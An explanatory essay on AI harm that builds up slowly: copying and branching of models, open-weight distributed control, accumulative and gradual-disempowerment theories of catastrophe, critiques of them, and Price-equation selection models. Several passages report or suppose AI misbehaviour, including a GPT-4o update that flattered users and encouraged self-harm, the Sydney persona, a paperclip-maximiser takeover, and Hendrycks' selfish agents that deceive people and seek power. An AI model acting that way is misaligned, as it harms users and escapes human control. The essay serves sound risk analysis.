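# Harms That Accumulate Without an Incident as AI Systems Are Copied and Modified

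## What it means for harm to accumulate without an incident

Accumulative harm from artificial intelligence (AI) is harm that becomes serious as many small effects build up, with no single incident that accounts for it. Software is prone to this kind of harm because copying it costs almost nothing. A company can run one AI model on thousands of machines, and other companies can modify it into models of their own. A small flaw in the original can then spread to many systems, whose owners each see only a small part of its effects.

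In philosophy, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that a long run of modest AI-driven disruptions could end in the collapse of civilisation. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, the computer scientists Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out that every post in a social media feed can be acceptable while the feed as a whole narrows what a person sees. They suspect that daily use of chatbots could have similar effects.

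### Incidents and standing conditions

An incident has a time, a place, a victim and a cause. For example, when a self-driving car hits a cyclist at a junction on a Tuesday evening, investigators pull the logs, look for the part of the software that failed, and count the case as one incident. Most record-keeping on AI harm is built around events like this. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, collects alleged harm or near-harm events that involve an AI system (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an incident more widely, as an "event, circumstance or series of events" that leads directly or indirectly to harm (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). The word "circumstance" leaves some room for harm that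 builds up slowly.

A standing condition is an ongoing harm spread over many people, with no clear start or end and no single incident. Epidemiologists can estimate how many deaths urban air pollution causes in a year, for example, but can rarely identify which ones. In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), the literary scholar Rob Nixon called such environmental harms "slow violence", meaning destruction that happens gradually and out of sight. He argued that because people usually think of violence as "event focused, time bound, and body bound", the casualties of toxic waste or a warming climate mostly go uncounted.

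Li and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI counterpart, in which a person keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible reading of events and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who inspected any one reply would pass it. Over many sessions, though, the chatbot may keep confirming the same account and learn which explanations the person accepts, until other readings become hard to consider.

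Event-based assessment means any method that finds or measures harm by looking for separate incidents, each with a time, a place and a cause. It works well for the cyclist but badly for the chatbot user. Some harms are too diffuse, private or personal for people to report one at a time. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives the example of self-harm connected with conversational AI, and recommends using population surveys and company data instead. Some laws have a similar gap. California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced models, refers to "a single incident" and, as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out, doesn't provide for adding smaller incidents together.

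The two categories can overlap, because a standing condition can cause recognisable incidents and contribute to a later disaster. Not every gradual change is a harm. People ask for advice because they want to think or act differently afterwards, so anyone who alleges accumulative harm has to name the bad outcome and show that AI use contributes to it.

### Copies, branches and lineages

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has it can run as many copies of the model as their computers can handle. Replication means making more of these running copies, whether people or the system itself makes them. Copies of one model share its defects, so they tend to err in the same direction, whereas many of the varied mistakes made by ten thousand clerks would cancel out. This is why Hacker, Edwards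 and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, worry about a single biased model being used for hiring, lending and content moderation at once.

Branching is the making of modified descendants from one model. Developers have several ways to do it:

- Fine-tuning starts from a model's existing weights and trains them further on additional data, for instance to make a general model good at legal drafting.
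- Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one.
- Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student's developer need never see the teacher's weights.

All of these yield a derivative model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses a narrower definition, counting a model as derived only if it reuses another model's weights, which leaves out pure distillation. The wider sense is more useful for studying how defects spread, because a student model can learn the flaws in its teacher's outputs.

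A version is one state of a model or system in a series of releases or modifications. A lineage is a model together with the models it descends from and those derived from it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) describes lineages as family trees, in which a root model has fine-tuned children that can have children of their own. Weaknesses pass from parent to child but not from child to parent. Merged models don't quite fit this structure because they have several parents, and a tree allows each model only one.

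A model's lineage can quickly come to include several companies. The Chinese company DeepSeek took two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, a mathematics model from its competitor Alibaba, and trained them on outputs of its own model R1. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examines twelve models that other developers built on the results, and finds R1's signature in the responses of all twelve. A firm that adopts one of the twelve may not know that it is also relying on the work of at least two earlier developers. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, hosted 2.9 million model repositories by July 2026. Developers there can choose whether to name the model they built on, and nobody verifies what they enter. *modelDNA* (2026) cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of the platform's models had no documented parentage.

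### Distributed control

A company that offers a model over the internet without releasing its weights can correct every copy at once. OpenAI did this in 2025, when it went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o because its April update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run, copy or modify it. People download it more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI cannot recall those copies.

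Hosting platforms can take a model down, which stops casual users from finding it, but copies on private machines remain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of researchers, adds that a developer who publishes a corrected version cannot guarantee that anyone will switch to it. The result is distributed control, in which many parties run or modify copies and none can stop or correct them all. Nobody can monitor all the copies either. When a model has been modified several times in several countries, it is also hard to establish who is responsible for a defect.

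The same properties make open-weight models valuable. Outside researchers can examine them, speakers of small languages can adapt them, and a hospital can run one without sending patient data elsewhere. Keeping weights private is only a partial remedy, because a competitor can distil a private model into a derivative that the original company cannot control.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a model helps insurers settle claims, and a defect makes it underpay the customer by $200 in one decision out of 10,000. All copies together make 50 million decisions a day, so they make 5,000 errors a day, which cost customers $1 million. After 1,000 days, a little under three years, customers have lost $1 billion through underpayments of $200 each.

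Nobody in this example has much reason to notice a pattern. An insurer that settles 2,000 claims a day encounters the defect about once every five days. Perhaps the customer complains, and the insurer pays the missing $200 and closes the file. Only someone who pooled the records of many insurers would see the pattern, and competing firms have little reason to allow that.

Suppose that on day 1,000 the developer finds the defect anyway and repairs its own model the same afternoon. Half of the decisions run on derivative models that other firms made from downloaded weights, and the developer cannot update those models. Its fix therefore cuts customers' losses from $1 million a day to $500,000. If nobody else acts, customers lose another $1 billion over the next 2,000 days.

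The billion does not by itself show that the model did more harm than good, because human claims handlers make errors too. If they made more of them, customers gained from the change despite the defect. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* accounts for this by subtracting whatever harm the system displaced. It also relates the total to the amount of use, so that a system does not look dangerous just because it is popular. A large total does show that the harm deserves measuring, which none of the 5,000 daily errors could show alone.

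### Three forms of build-up

In the insurance case, the harms simply add up. Each error leaves the next one as likely as before, twice as many decisions would double the loss, and the total stops growing when the errors stop. People who judge one step at a time can still underestimate the total. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that each open-weight release may add an acceptable amount of risk to what already exists, but a long series of them can add a great deal.

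Small harms can also reinforce one another, each making the next more likely or more severe. Suppose the insurers' developers train every new version partly on the previous one's decisions, including its mistakes, and this raises the error rate by 10% per version. After eight versions the rate is 1.1⁸, or about 2.1 times what it was, and the daily loss has grown from $1 million to about $2.1 million with no increase in use. Li and colleagues are referring to reinforcement when they write that accumulation is "more than a count of small failures". For example, repetition can make a claim more believable, and a request for personal details becomes more persuasive once trust has grown. The order of events therefore matters, which it wouldn't if the harms simply added up, and a good answer at the right moment can weaken the whole pattern. Selection, the process by which variants that get copied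 more often become a larger share of the population, may also reinforce harm if the harmful trait helps a variant spread.

A slow weakening that ends in sudden collapse is different, because the running total of damage may barely move while the capacity to absorb a shock shrinks. The insurers, satisfied with the model, might gradually let go the staff who could settle claims by hand. Losses would stay at $1 million a day for years. If the model then went out of service for two weeks, no claims would be paid at all, whereas the same outage would once have meant overtime and a backlog. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, disruptions likewise wear down the resilience of institutions and markets until a modest trigger pushes them past a tipping point. An investigator would find an incident with a date and an obvious cause, the outage, and might well leave the staff cuts out of the report.

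Each kind of accumulation requires different evidence. Researchers can establish a sum by measuring the harm in a sample of decisions and scaling it up to the total. To show reinforcement, they must measure the same people or models repeatedly and identify how one harm leads to the next. Hidden weakening is the hardest to show, because someone must have measured resilience before the shock.

### Structural change, irreversibility and catastrophe

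Structural change is a lasting change in how institutions, markets or skills are organised, as opposed to damage to one person or thing. Hacker and colleagues illustrate the difference with false statements by chatbots. ChatGPT wrongly linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children. This was a grave injury to him, but an isolated one as long as such cases remain exceptional. If plausible falsehoods become so common that courts and voters stop trusting evidence in general, they damage an institution, and compensating individuals would not repair it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, has a category for harm at this level, covering labour, markets, institutions, the information ecosystem and the environment. Its coding rules also assign any harm that exists only in aggregate to this category. That rule is convenient for sorting cases, but it groups aggregate harm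 with structural change. The insurance customers' billion exists as a large harm only in aggregate, and it need not have changed how anything is organised.

A change is effectively irreversible if nobody can restore an equivalent earlier state at a bearable cost and within a useful time. The natural way to test this is to look at cases where people tried to reverse a change. Insurers could refund the underpaid claims in a few months if they had the records. They could also train new claims handlers, though perhaps not before the next outage. Releasing a model's weights is irreversible in a stricter sense, because nobody can recover every copy, however much they spend. The consequences of the release may still be reversible, because users may replace the old model with a better one that lacks the defect.

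"Catastrophic" also needs a standard, or any large enough total will seem to qualify. A billion dollars over three years, for example, is less than a thousandth of one per cent of one year's world output. Kasirzadeh uses the most demanding standard, existential catastrophe: human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. A lower standard, closer to the criteria Hacker and colleagues propose for systemic risk, is severe and effectively irreversible damage to the basic functions of a whole society. Neither standard requires deaths. Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, could meet both while everyone involved remained alive and, for a time, fairly prosperous.

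## Arguments that small disruptions can add up to catastrophe

In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord, who studies threats to humanity's survival, defined an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and excluded combinations of events that are bad only in sum. His definition requires a moment at which humanity failed. Most writing on existential risk from AI has imagined such a moment, usually the loss of control over a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human.

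Kasirzadeh argues that many modest disruptions could leave society so fragile that it collapses. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of a society even while it continues to work well. Both papers describe possible chains of causes without measuring whether one is under way, so the main test of each argument is whether each step would follow from the one before.

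### The decisive view

Kasirzadeh calls the usual picture the decisive hypothesis. Its best-known illustration is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The example relies on the ideas that a very intelligent system could have any goal, including a trivial one, and that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. The paperclip maker therefore takes over computers, factories and power stations, and disables anyone who tries to stop it. Each gain in power makes the next one easier, and nothing outside the system is strong enough to resist.

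The disagreement is partly about words, because Ord's definition doesn't quite rule out slow causes. He has contrasted nuclear war, which could come suddenly, with climate change, which builds gradually from the small effects of everyone's choices. A decline that becomes irreversible must also do so at some point, even if nobody can say when.

If the danger comes from one superintelligent system, governments should concentrate on the few organisations that could build it, and Kasirzadeh recommends centralised international controls. For accumulating risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators do. The two views also differ on which present-day harms matter. In a 2023 interview that Kasirzadeh cites, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that the ethical concerns of the researcher Timnit Gebru were not "existentially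 serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is right, some harms that people usually class as ethical concerns, such as manipulation and mass surveillance, are early stages of an existential risk.

### From disturbance to collapse

Kasirzadeh takes her method from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. Her account has four stages:

1. Something goes wrong on a small scale. For example, one AI model has a bug, or corrupted data gets into a training set.
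2. The disturbance spreads along existing connections, as when one trading error sets off automated responses across a market.
3. The effects compound. Other systems build on a faulty output and make it worse, or the disturbance travels round a loop and returns larger than it started.
4. The weakened system reaches a tipping point, where a small push causes a large and sudden change. Kasirzadeh compares this to a glass that shatters under increasing pressure.

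A society can go through the early stages many times and partly recover in between. Kasirzadeh draws the path as a zigzag that trends towards greater fragility. Fragility only builds up this way if disruptions arrive faster than society recovers from them. Suppose a country needs two years to recover from a disruption of a certain size. It would recover fully between disruptions that came every five years, but if they came every year, each would hit it in a worse state than the last, even if they never got bigger. The size of the individual harms is therefore weak evidence for or against the hypothesis, and researchers would have to compare the rate of damage with the rate of repair.

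Some disruptions may also slow recovery. Kasirzadeh gives the example of a government that uses AI to watch its citizens. They resist, the government responds with more surveillance, and each round leaves democratic institutions weaker and so less able to stop the next one. Beyond politics, she expects similar loops within the economy and the armed forces, and between all three. For instance, automation might widen inequality, which makes political manipulation easier, and that manipulation makes it harder to pass laws that would reduce inequality.

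### The MISTER scenario

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER", named after the harms that build up in it: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. AI assistants run much of daily life, and even mirrors and refrigerators are online. Criminals break into these devices and link them into networks that attack power grids. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and people who know they are being watched censor themselves. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs, while the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Governments hoped a universal basic income would help, but companies resisted the taxes needed to pay for it.

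Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents at once. Financial markets, already destabilised by AI-driven manipulation, crash. Riots break out, and years of disinformation have left people too divided to cooperate in restoring order. Because conditions are changing so fast, AI systems that used to make minor errors now make serious ones, and the failures reach hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to organise a common response. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

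The years of erosion are supposed to explain why people can't recover from the blackout. In a society with reliable news, spare money and trusted institutions, the same attack would do terrible damage, but engineers would eventually restore power and people would rebuild. The scenario doesn't demonstrate this very well. The hypothesis is that a modest trigger is enough once society is fragile, but a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be one of the worst disasters in history whatever had happened beforehand, so we can't tell how much of the collapse comes from the erosion and how much from the attack. A better test would keep the attack the same and vary the erosion, or look for the smallest shock that could still bring down the society of 2040. Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations of roughly this kind and leaves open where the critical thresholds lie.

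Her account still ends in a triggering event, the blackout. A historian could date it, and Ord could reasonably call it the decisive moment.

The hardest step in the argument is from collapse to permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected. She points to COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread fast, but weaker evidence that the damage lasts, since most economies were growing again within a couple of years.

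Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, discusses a smaller precedent with the same limitation, the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. One large sell order led high-frequency trading algorithms to sell in turn, and US share indices lost almost $1 trillion in value. The crash fits Kasirzadeh's account because traders had gradually automated the market over years, which made a sudden failure possible. But the fall and recovery together took less than half an hour, and regulators soon introduced rules that pause trading in a share when its price moves too quickly.

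### Institutions that stop needing people

The idea that AI could do enormous harm without any dramatic failure is older than either paper. In "What failure looks like" (2019), which Kulveit and colleagues quote, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a world that keeps getting better at pursuing what it can measure, while people gradually lose the ability to pursue anything else. The same year, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe objected that the usual sorting of AI risks into accidents and misuse draws attention to the last step before the harm. They added a third category, "structure", for the ways a technology changes the conditions under which everyone makes decisions.

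Kulveit and colleagues begin with two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. People deliberately steer them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and these institutions have always needed people to function. Even a ruler who cares only about tax revenue benefits from a population that is healthy and educated enough to earn money. Kulveit and colleagues call the influence that comes from this need implicit alignment. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it, and people may credit laws or good intentions for what the need for workers achieved.

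Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to replace workers wherever AI is cheaper or better, and to lose business to competitors if they don't. Each replacement can be a sensible business decision, but most people influence what the economy produces by spending their wages. Suppose, in an invented example, that households account for 60 of every 100 units of spending. The economy then grows to 400 units, but automation holds down wages and household spending rises only to 80. People can buy a third more than before, yet their share of spending has fallen from 60% to 20%. Most demand now comes from elsewhere, such as companies buying computing power for their AI systems, so producers have less reason to care what people want. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this relative loss from an absolute one, in which people can no longer afford even what they need to live.

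Culture depends on people too, who have always written the songs, told the stories and decided which ideas to pass on. An idea that ruins everyone who believes it tends to die out because few people are left to spread it. That check becomes weaker if AI systems produce and spread most of what people read and watch, and perhaps act as their companions. Ideas could then become common because they hold attention or serve a commercial interest, even if they harm the people who adopt them.

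States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and people in those roles can refuse to cooperate. Several governments have fallen after soldiers refused to fire on a crowd. A state that taxes AI profits and uses AI systems in place of officials and police would depend much less on its citizens. Even if elections continued, the state would have little incentive to represent its citizens and less reason to fear them.

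If only one of these institutions stopped serving people, they could use the others to correct it. Voters who lose their jobs can elect a government that taxes automation, and journalists can expose a government that stops listening. Kulveit and colleagues think this remedy will fail because the institution that needs correcting can also influence the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which gets them friendlier laws and more profit. The argument therefore depends on all three losses happening at roughly the same time. If courts, newspapers or legislatures in even a few large countries stayed independent of AI companies' money, they could interrupt this cycle.

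This account requires no trigger or breakdown, and there may never be an identifiable day when people lost control. It also ends differently from Kasirzadeh's, in a society that may be rich and stable but no longer responds to people. A measure that helps against one danger may therefore do nothing about the other. Backup systems and well-defended power grids would help prevent the collapse of 2040, but an AI-run grid that never fails would still be one more institution that no longer depends on people.

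Chin puts both accounts under one heading, "gradual loss of control". Chin's definition follows Kasirzadeh, with small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event, but the worked example follows Kulveit and colleagues, with AI displacing workers until people lose their autonomy. Chin points out that regulators can try to keep models from helping to build biological weapons, because hardly anyone wants that ability. They can't do the same with a general ability to do useful work, since that ability is why people want AI. Most precautions would therefore have to come later, in how employers adopt AI and how governments support people who lose their incomes.

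### Is need what keeps institutions decent?

The weakest premise in the argument for gradual disempowerment may be that institutions serve people mainly because the institutions need them. Rich countries spend a great deal on pensioners and on people too ill to work, whose labour they don't need. Oil states are another rough comparison. Many governments funded by oil revenue are unaccountable to their citizens, which fits the argument, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one.

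A defender of the premise could fairly reply that pensioners vote and have relatives who work, and that Norway still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals and army. But the premise is hard to test. No society has ever stopped needing most of its people, so there is no historical evidence on whether law, habit and affection would be enough without that need. Norway does suggest that it matters what institutions are like before the need declines.

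The argument also has to explain why people couldn't take back control later. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) suggests that governments will keep moving money and staff to whichever crisis attracts the most attention, so work on prevention never gets finished and the experts who could do it leave. Eventually too few people would know how to run an institution without AI, or even how to question its recommendations. The insurers who let go of their claims handlers had the same problem.

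In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls below the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as procedures for contesting AI decisions delay this to between 25 and 35 years but don't prevent it. These figures come from an illustrative model that assumes the loops in question, so they aren't forecasts. The model can show that the story is consistent, but not that any real government is losing capacity at that speed.

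### What copying and branching add

Neither argument requires AI systems to be copies of one another. AI could still replace workers and destabilise markets if every company trained its own model from scratch. But copying makes both outcomes easier to reach and affects how harm would build up.

Copying AI systems affects Kasirzadeh's account mainly by giving separate disruptions a shared cause. Suppose that ten banks each rely on an AI model that fails badly in 5% of years. If the models are unrelated and fail independently, at least one bank is in trouble in about 40% of years, but all ten fail in the same year only about once in ten trillion years. If the banks instead run copies of a single model, and a defect affects every copy at once, all ten fail in 5% of years and none fail in the rest. The average number of failures is the same, one every two years. A regulator who counted only the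 years with an incident would conclude that the shared model was eight times safer. But with unrelated models, healthy banks can take over a failed bank's customers, while a defect in the shared model leaves no healthy banks to do so.

Real systems would fall somewhere between these extremes, because banks use their models in different ways and have other safeguards. Kasirzadeh touches on this when she mentions a bug that makes dependent systems fail and corrupted data that spreads through "shared training pipelines". In her main account, however, different kinds of AI system disturb different parts of society, and the disturbances combine later. If many of those systems descend from one model, the disturbances could start at the same time. The accumulation she describes would then need less time and fewer coincidences.

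Kulveit and colleagues emphasize scale, pointing out that a human expert needs years of training and cannot be copied, whereas a company can copy a capable AI system as soon as it exists. Earlier machines usually replaced workers in one trade at a time, and many of those workers or their children found jobs in another. A general-purpose model that learns to do legal research may well be able to do accounting and customer service too, and its developer can offer all three at once. Displaced workers then have fewer other jobs to move into, and institutions have less time to adjust before they stop needing people.

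Copying can make a trait persist as well. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", the erratic personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. People wrote about it at length online, and later models learned from data that included those accounts. Withdrawing a chatbot does not remove such accounts from its successors' training data. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses the term "foundational imprints" for the lasting traces of early decisions about training data and about which instructions a model should obey. These decisions may carry over to successor systems. None of these arguments can settle whether particular traits do pass from one version to the next, which has to be tested by experiment.

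The arguments by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues almost entirely omit branching, and it is not obvious whether branching raises or lowers the risk. Modified descendants may differ enough that a defect in one doesn't affect the rest, which would make the ten banks safer. Some developers will remove a flaw that others keep. But nobody can make all of them remove it, and a variant can spread widely without serving people well. Branching also makes resistance harder. Workers can strike against an employer, and voters can press their government to regulate a developer, but neither group has much influence over a stranger abroad who runs a modified copy.

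### Would people resist?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that both papers describe a society that slides towards disaster and hardly resists. He believes they rely too much on technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. He objects in particular that they include only positive feedback, which strengthens whatever change is under way, and leave out negative feedback, which counteracts it, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating off.

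Jedlička's argument has many historical precedents. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots from 1830. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt training data, and the Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023 partly to limit studios' use of AI. Many of the workers who now feel threatened are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than farm labourers were. Jedlička adds that people act on what they believe is happening, much as rumours can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers withdraw their money. Whether the public blames AI for a round of redundancies may therefore matter more than whether AI caused it.

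Jedlička expects this to split societies. People whose jobs and investments depend on AI could form a bloc to defend it, and people who have lost work or independence could form another to fight it. He suggests that the expectation of superintelligent AI alone might set off an upheaval large enough to redirect or stop its development, which he calls a "social singularity". In this way, people who hear a warning can prevent what it predicts. Warnings about gradual disempowerment are spreading beyond academic papers. In October 2026, CBS News covered the idea in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

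The objection goes too far as a literal claim about the two papers. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and writes about the point at which negative feedback can no longer contain an escalating process. The citizens in her surveillance example resist, but she doesn't explain why their resistance should fail. In her example it provokes more surveillance. Protest has led governments to give way in other cases, and she offers no way to tell in advance which will happen.

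Kulveit and colleagues also answered much of the objection before Jedlička made it. They ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and reply "Not necessarily". A government that relies on AI for its security has less to fear from protesters, since it no longer depends on soldiers who might change sides. AI could also give states enough influence over culture to make it harder for people to organise at all. Jedlička mentions the security point but considers this treatment of conflict too brief.

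Jedlička's own examples partly support Kulveit and colleagues. The Luddites lost, and Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Over the following century, British workers won safer factories, legal trade unions and the vote. Strikes were one of their strongest means of pressure, and strikes work because employers need the people who walk out. The film and television writers won limits on AI in 2023 while studios still needed writers. So the disagreement is largely about timing. Resistance has a good chance if people organise while institutions still depend on them, and a much poorer one afterwards. Accumulative harm makes early organisation harder because no single event shows people what they are losing. Job losses are an exception because people notice them at once, and they may draw attention to the other harms.

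Resistance would not necessarily make the future safer. A conflict between supporters and opponents of AI could be one of the disruptions that weaken society in Kasirzadeh's account, or could even trigger the catastrophe. Jedlička acknowledges that an uprising might fail and leave the existing order stronger for decades, and that disempowerment could proceed for a long time before any unrest breaks out. He also warns against assuming that humanity will correct its course again just because it always has so far. His criticism is a strong argument against expecting a smooth decline, but a much weaker one against expecting a catastrophe.

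Another of Jedlička's objections may be more damaging to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. They fear that disempowerment will be global and permanent, but he replies that AI will spread at different speeds under different institutions. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger worker protections than the United States, and the Chinese government tightly controls both companies and public debate. If people in even one large region kept their influence, they could show others an alternative.

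Kulveit and colleagues would presumably point to competition, since they expect those who keep using human labour to lose out to those who don't. This is convincing for two firms that sell the same product but less so for states, because countries with very different taxes and labour laws have long existed side by side. A country can survive being poorer than its neighbour unless the neighbour turns its wealth into military power and uses it.

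### Does slow adoption protect people?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and the need to protect patients. They think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

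Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. They meant that its effects could be enormous, but that people should not think of it as a separate, superintelligent species. They also stressed that AI spreads slowly in fields where mistakes endanger lives. Their dispute is mainly with people who expect superintelligence to overcome obstacles easily, so readers have to infer what their view implies for harm that accumulates.

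Slow adoption clearly makes Kasirzadeh's scenario less likely, because the scenario requires disruptions to arrive faster than society can repair the damage, and slow adoption leaves more time for repairs. A hospital that introduces AI one department at a time can discover a fault before every department depends on the system. The two sides agree on much of the remedy, since Kasirzadeh thinks the danger comes from lost resilience and Kapoor and colleagues want to build more of it. They differ on whether institutions are strong enough to begin with. Kasirzadeh imagines institutions weakening under the same pressures that Kapoor and colleagues hope they will absorb.

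Slow adoption is a weaker objection to gradual disempowerment, which doesn't depend on rapid change. If organisations take 30 years instead of five to replace most of their staff, people have longer to organise and pass laws, but the delay helps only if they use it to do so. They may also have longer to get used to each step.

Some obstacles slowing AI down, such as old software or managers who haven't yet learned what AI can do, only postpone the replacement of people. Others are lasting reasons to keep people involved. For example, the law may require a human judge, or patients may insist on a human doctor. If enough obstacles are lasting, institutions will go on needing people, and the argument of Kulveit and colleagues fails at its first step. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first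 tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. This gap could keep people necessary for a while, but Kapoor and colleagues expect rapid improvement and plan to repeat the tests with better models, so it would be unwise to count on the gap as a lasting protection.

Kapoor and colleagues want to preserve institutions and also to remove obstacles that keep society from benefiting from AI, such as needlessly slow drug testing. These goals are in some tension because the obstacle is often a person whose approval the process requires. An official who takes three weeks to sign a form delays everyone, but can also refuse to sign. Reformers who want both speed and human influence would have to decide, case by case, which of these delays serve a purpose.

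## Mathematical models of selection among copied and modified systems

Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. focus mainly on AI's effects on society. Harm could also build up through changes in the population of AI systems. If people copy harmful models slightly more often than harmless ones, the population can become more harmful even if no single model gets worse. Biologists have studied this process in plants and animals for over a century, and several researchers have recently adapted the mathematics to AI.

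### Three conditions for selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions that together produce evolution by natural selection. The members of a population must vary, offspring must resemble their parents, and some variants must leave more offspring than others. None of these conditions involves genes, so they can apply to software.

AI models meet all three conditions to some degree. Developers create variation when they fine-tune or merge models, or give copies of one model different instructions. Inheritance is nearly perfect when someone copies a weights file, and weaker when they train a student model on a teacher's outputs. Reproduction is unequal because people run some models on thousands of machines and soon abandon others. However, "offspring" can mean either running copies or derivative models, and a model may have many of one and few of the other. For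 example, a company that keeps its weights private might run a million copies of a model that nobody else has built on.

The novelist Samuel Butler speculated in 1863 that machines would one day rule over people, and in a 1991 essay Farmer and Belin argued that self-reproducing artificial life-forms could evolve beyond human control. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition between companies and between armed forces could drive AI in this direction. Hendrycks imagines companies that each adapt AI agents to their own needs. A careful company tells its agents never to break the law, while a less careful one tells them not to get caught. The second company's agents can do everything the first company's can, plus some profitable things the first company's can't, so they tend to perform better and rivals adopt similar ones. After many rounds of this,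 the most common agents would be selfish, meaning that they deceive people and gain power with little regard for human interests, even though nobody intended this. Some developers might still build agents that care about people, but Hendrycks expects selfish agents to outcompete them.

This argument is verbal and leaves out how large the careless agents' advantage would have to be and how long they would take to spread.

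### The Price equation

Biologists use the Price equation, which takes its name from the geneticist George Price, to work out how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in roughly this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z) + Σₙ sₙ(z′ₙ − zₙ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- n labels a variant, and Σₙ means a sum over all variants.
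- zₙ is the amount of some trait in variant n, such as how often it misleads users. z̄ is the average over the whole population, and Δz̄ is the change in that average over one cycle of copying.
- fₙ is the variant's fitness, the number of copies it has in the next cycle for each copy it has now. f̄ is the average fitness.
- Cov is the covariance across the population, which is positive if variants with more of the trait also tend to leave more copies.
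- sₙ is the variant's share of the population after copying but before anyone modifies the copies. It equals xₙfₙ/f̄, where xₙ is the variant's share now.
- z′ₙ is the average amount of the trait in the variant's descendants after modification.

The first term is the effect of selection. The second is the effect of imperfect inheritance, and it is zero if every copy is exactly like its original.

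The equation shows that a harmful trait can spread without helping anyone. If a misleading model happens to be cheap, and people copy it for that reason, the covariance between misleading users and being copied is positive, and the average tendency to mislead rises. But the equation is true of any population as a matter of arithmetic, so it can't show that selection among AI systems is dangerous.

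### A copying advantage of 10%

In an invented example, one variant makes up 1% of a population, and each system of that variant leaves 1.1 times as many copies per cycle as any other system. The ratio of the variant to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each cycle. The variant reaches half the population when 1.1ᵗ = 99, where t is the number of cycles, so t = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48.

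The variant's share changes little in any one cycle. It rises by 0.1 percentage points in the first cycle and is still below 10% after 25. Its fastest growth, when its share is near 50%, is about 2.4 points per cycle. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change between the first two cycles with a conventional statistical test, a researcher would need to survey roughly 170,000 models in each. If the surveys were ten cycles apart, about 1,100 models in each would be enough.

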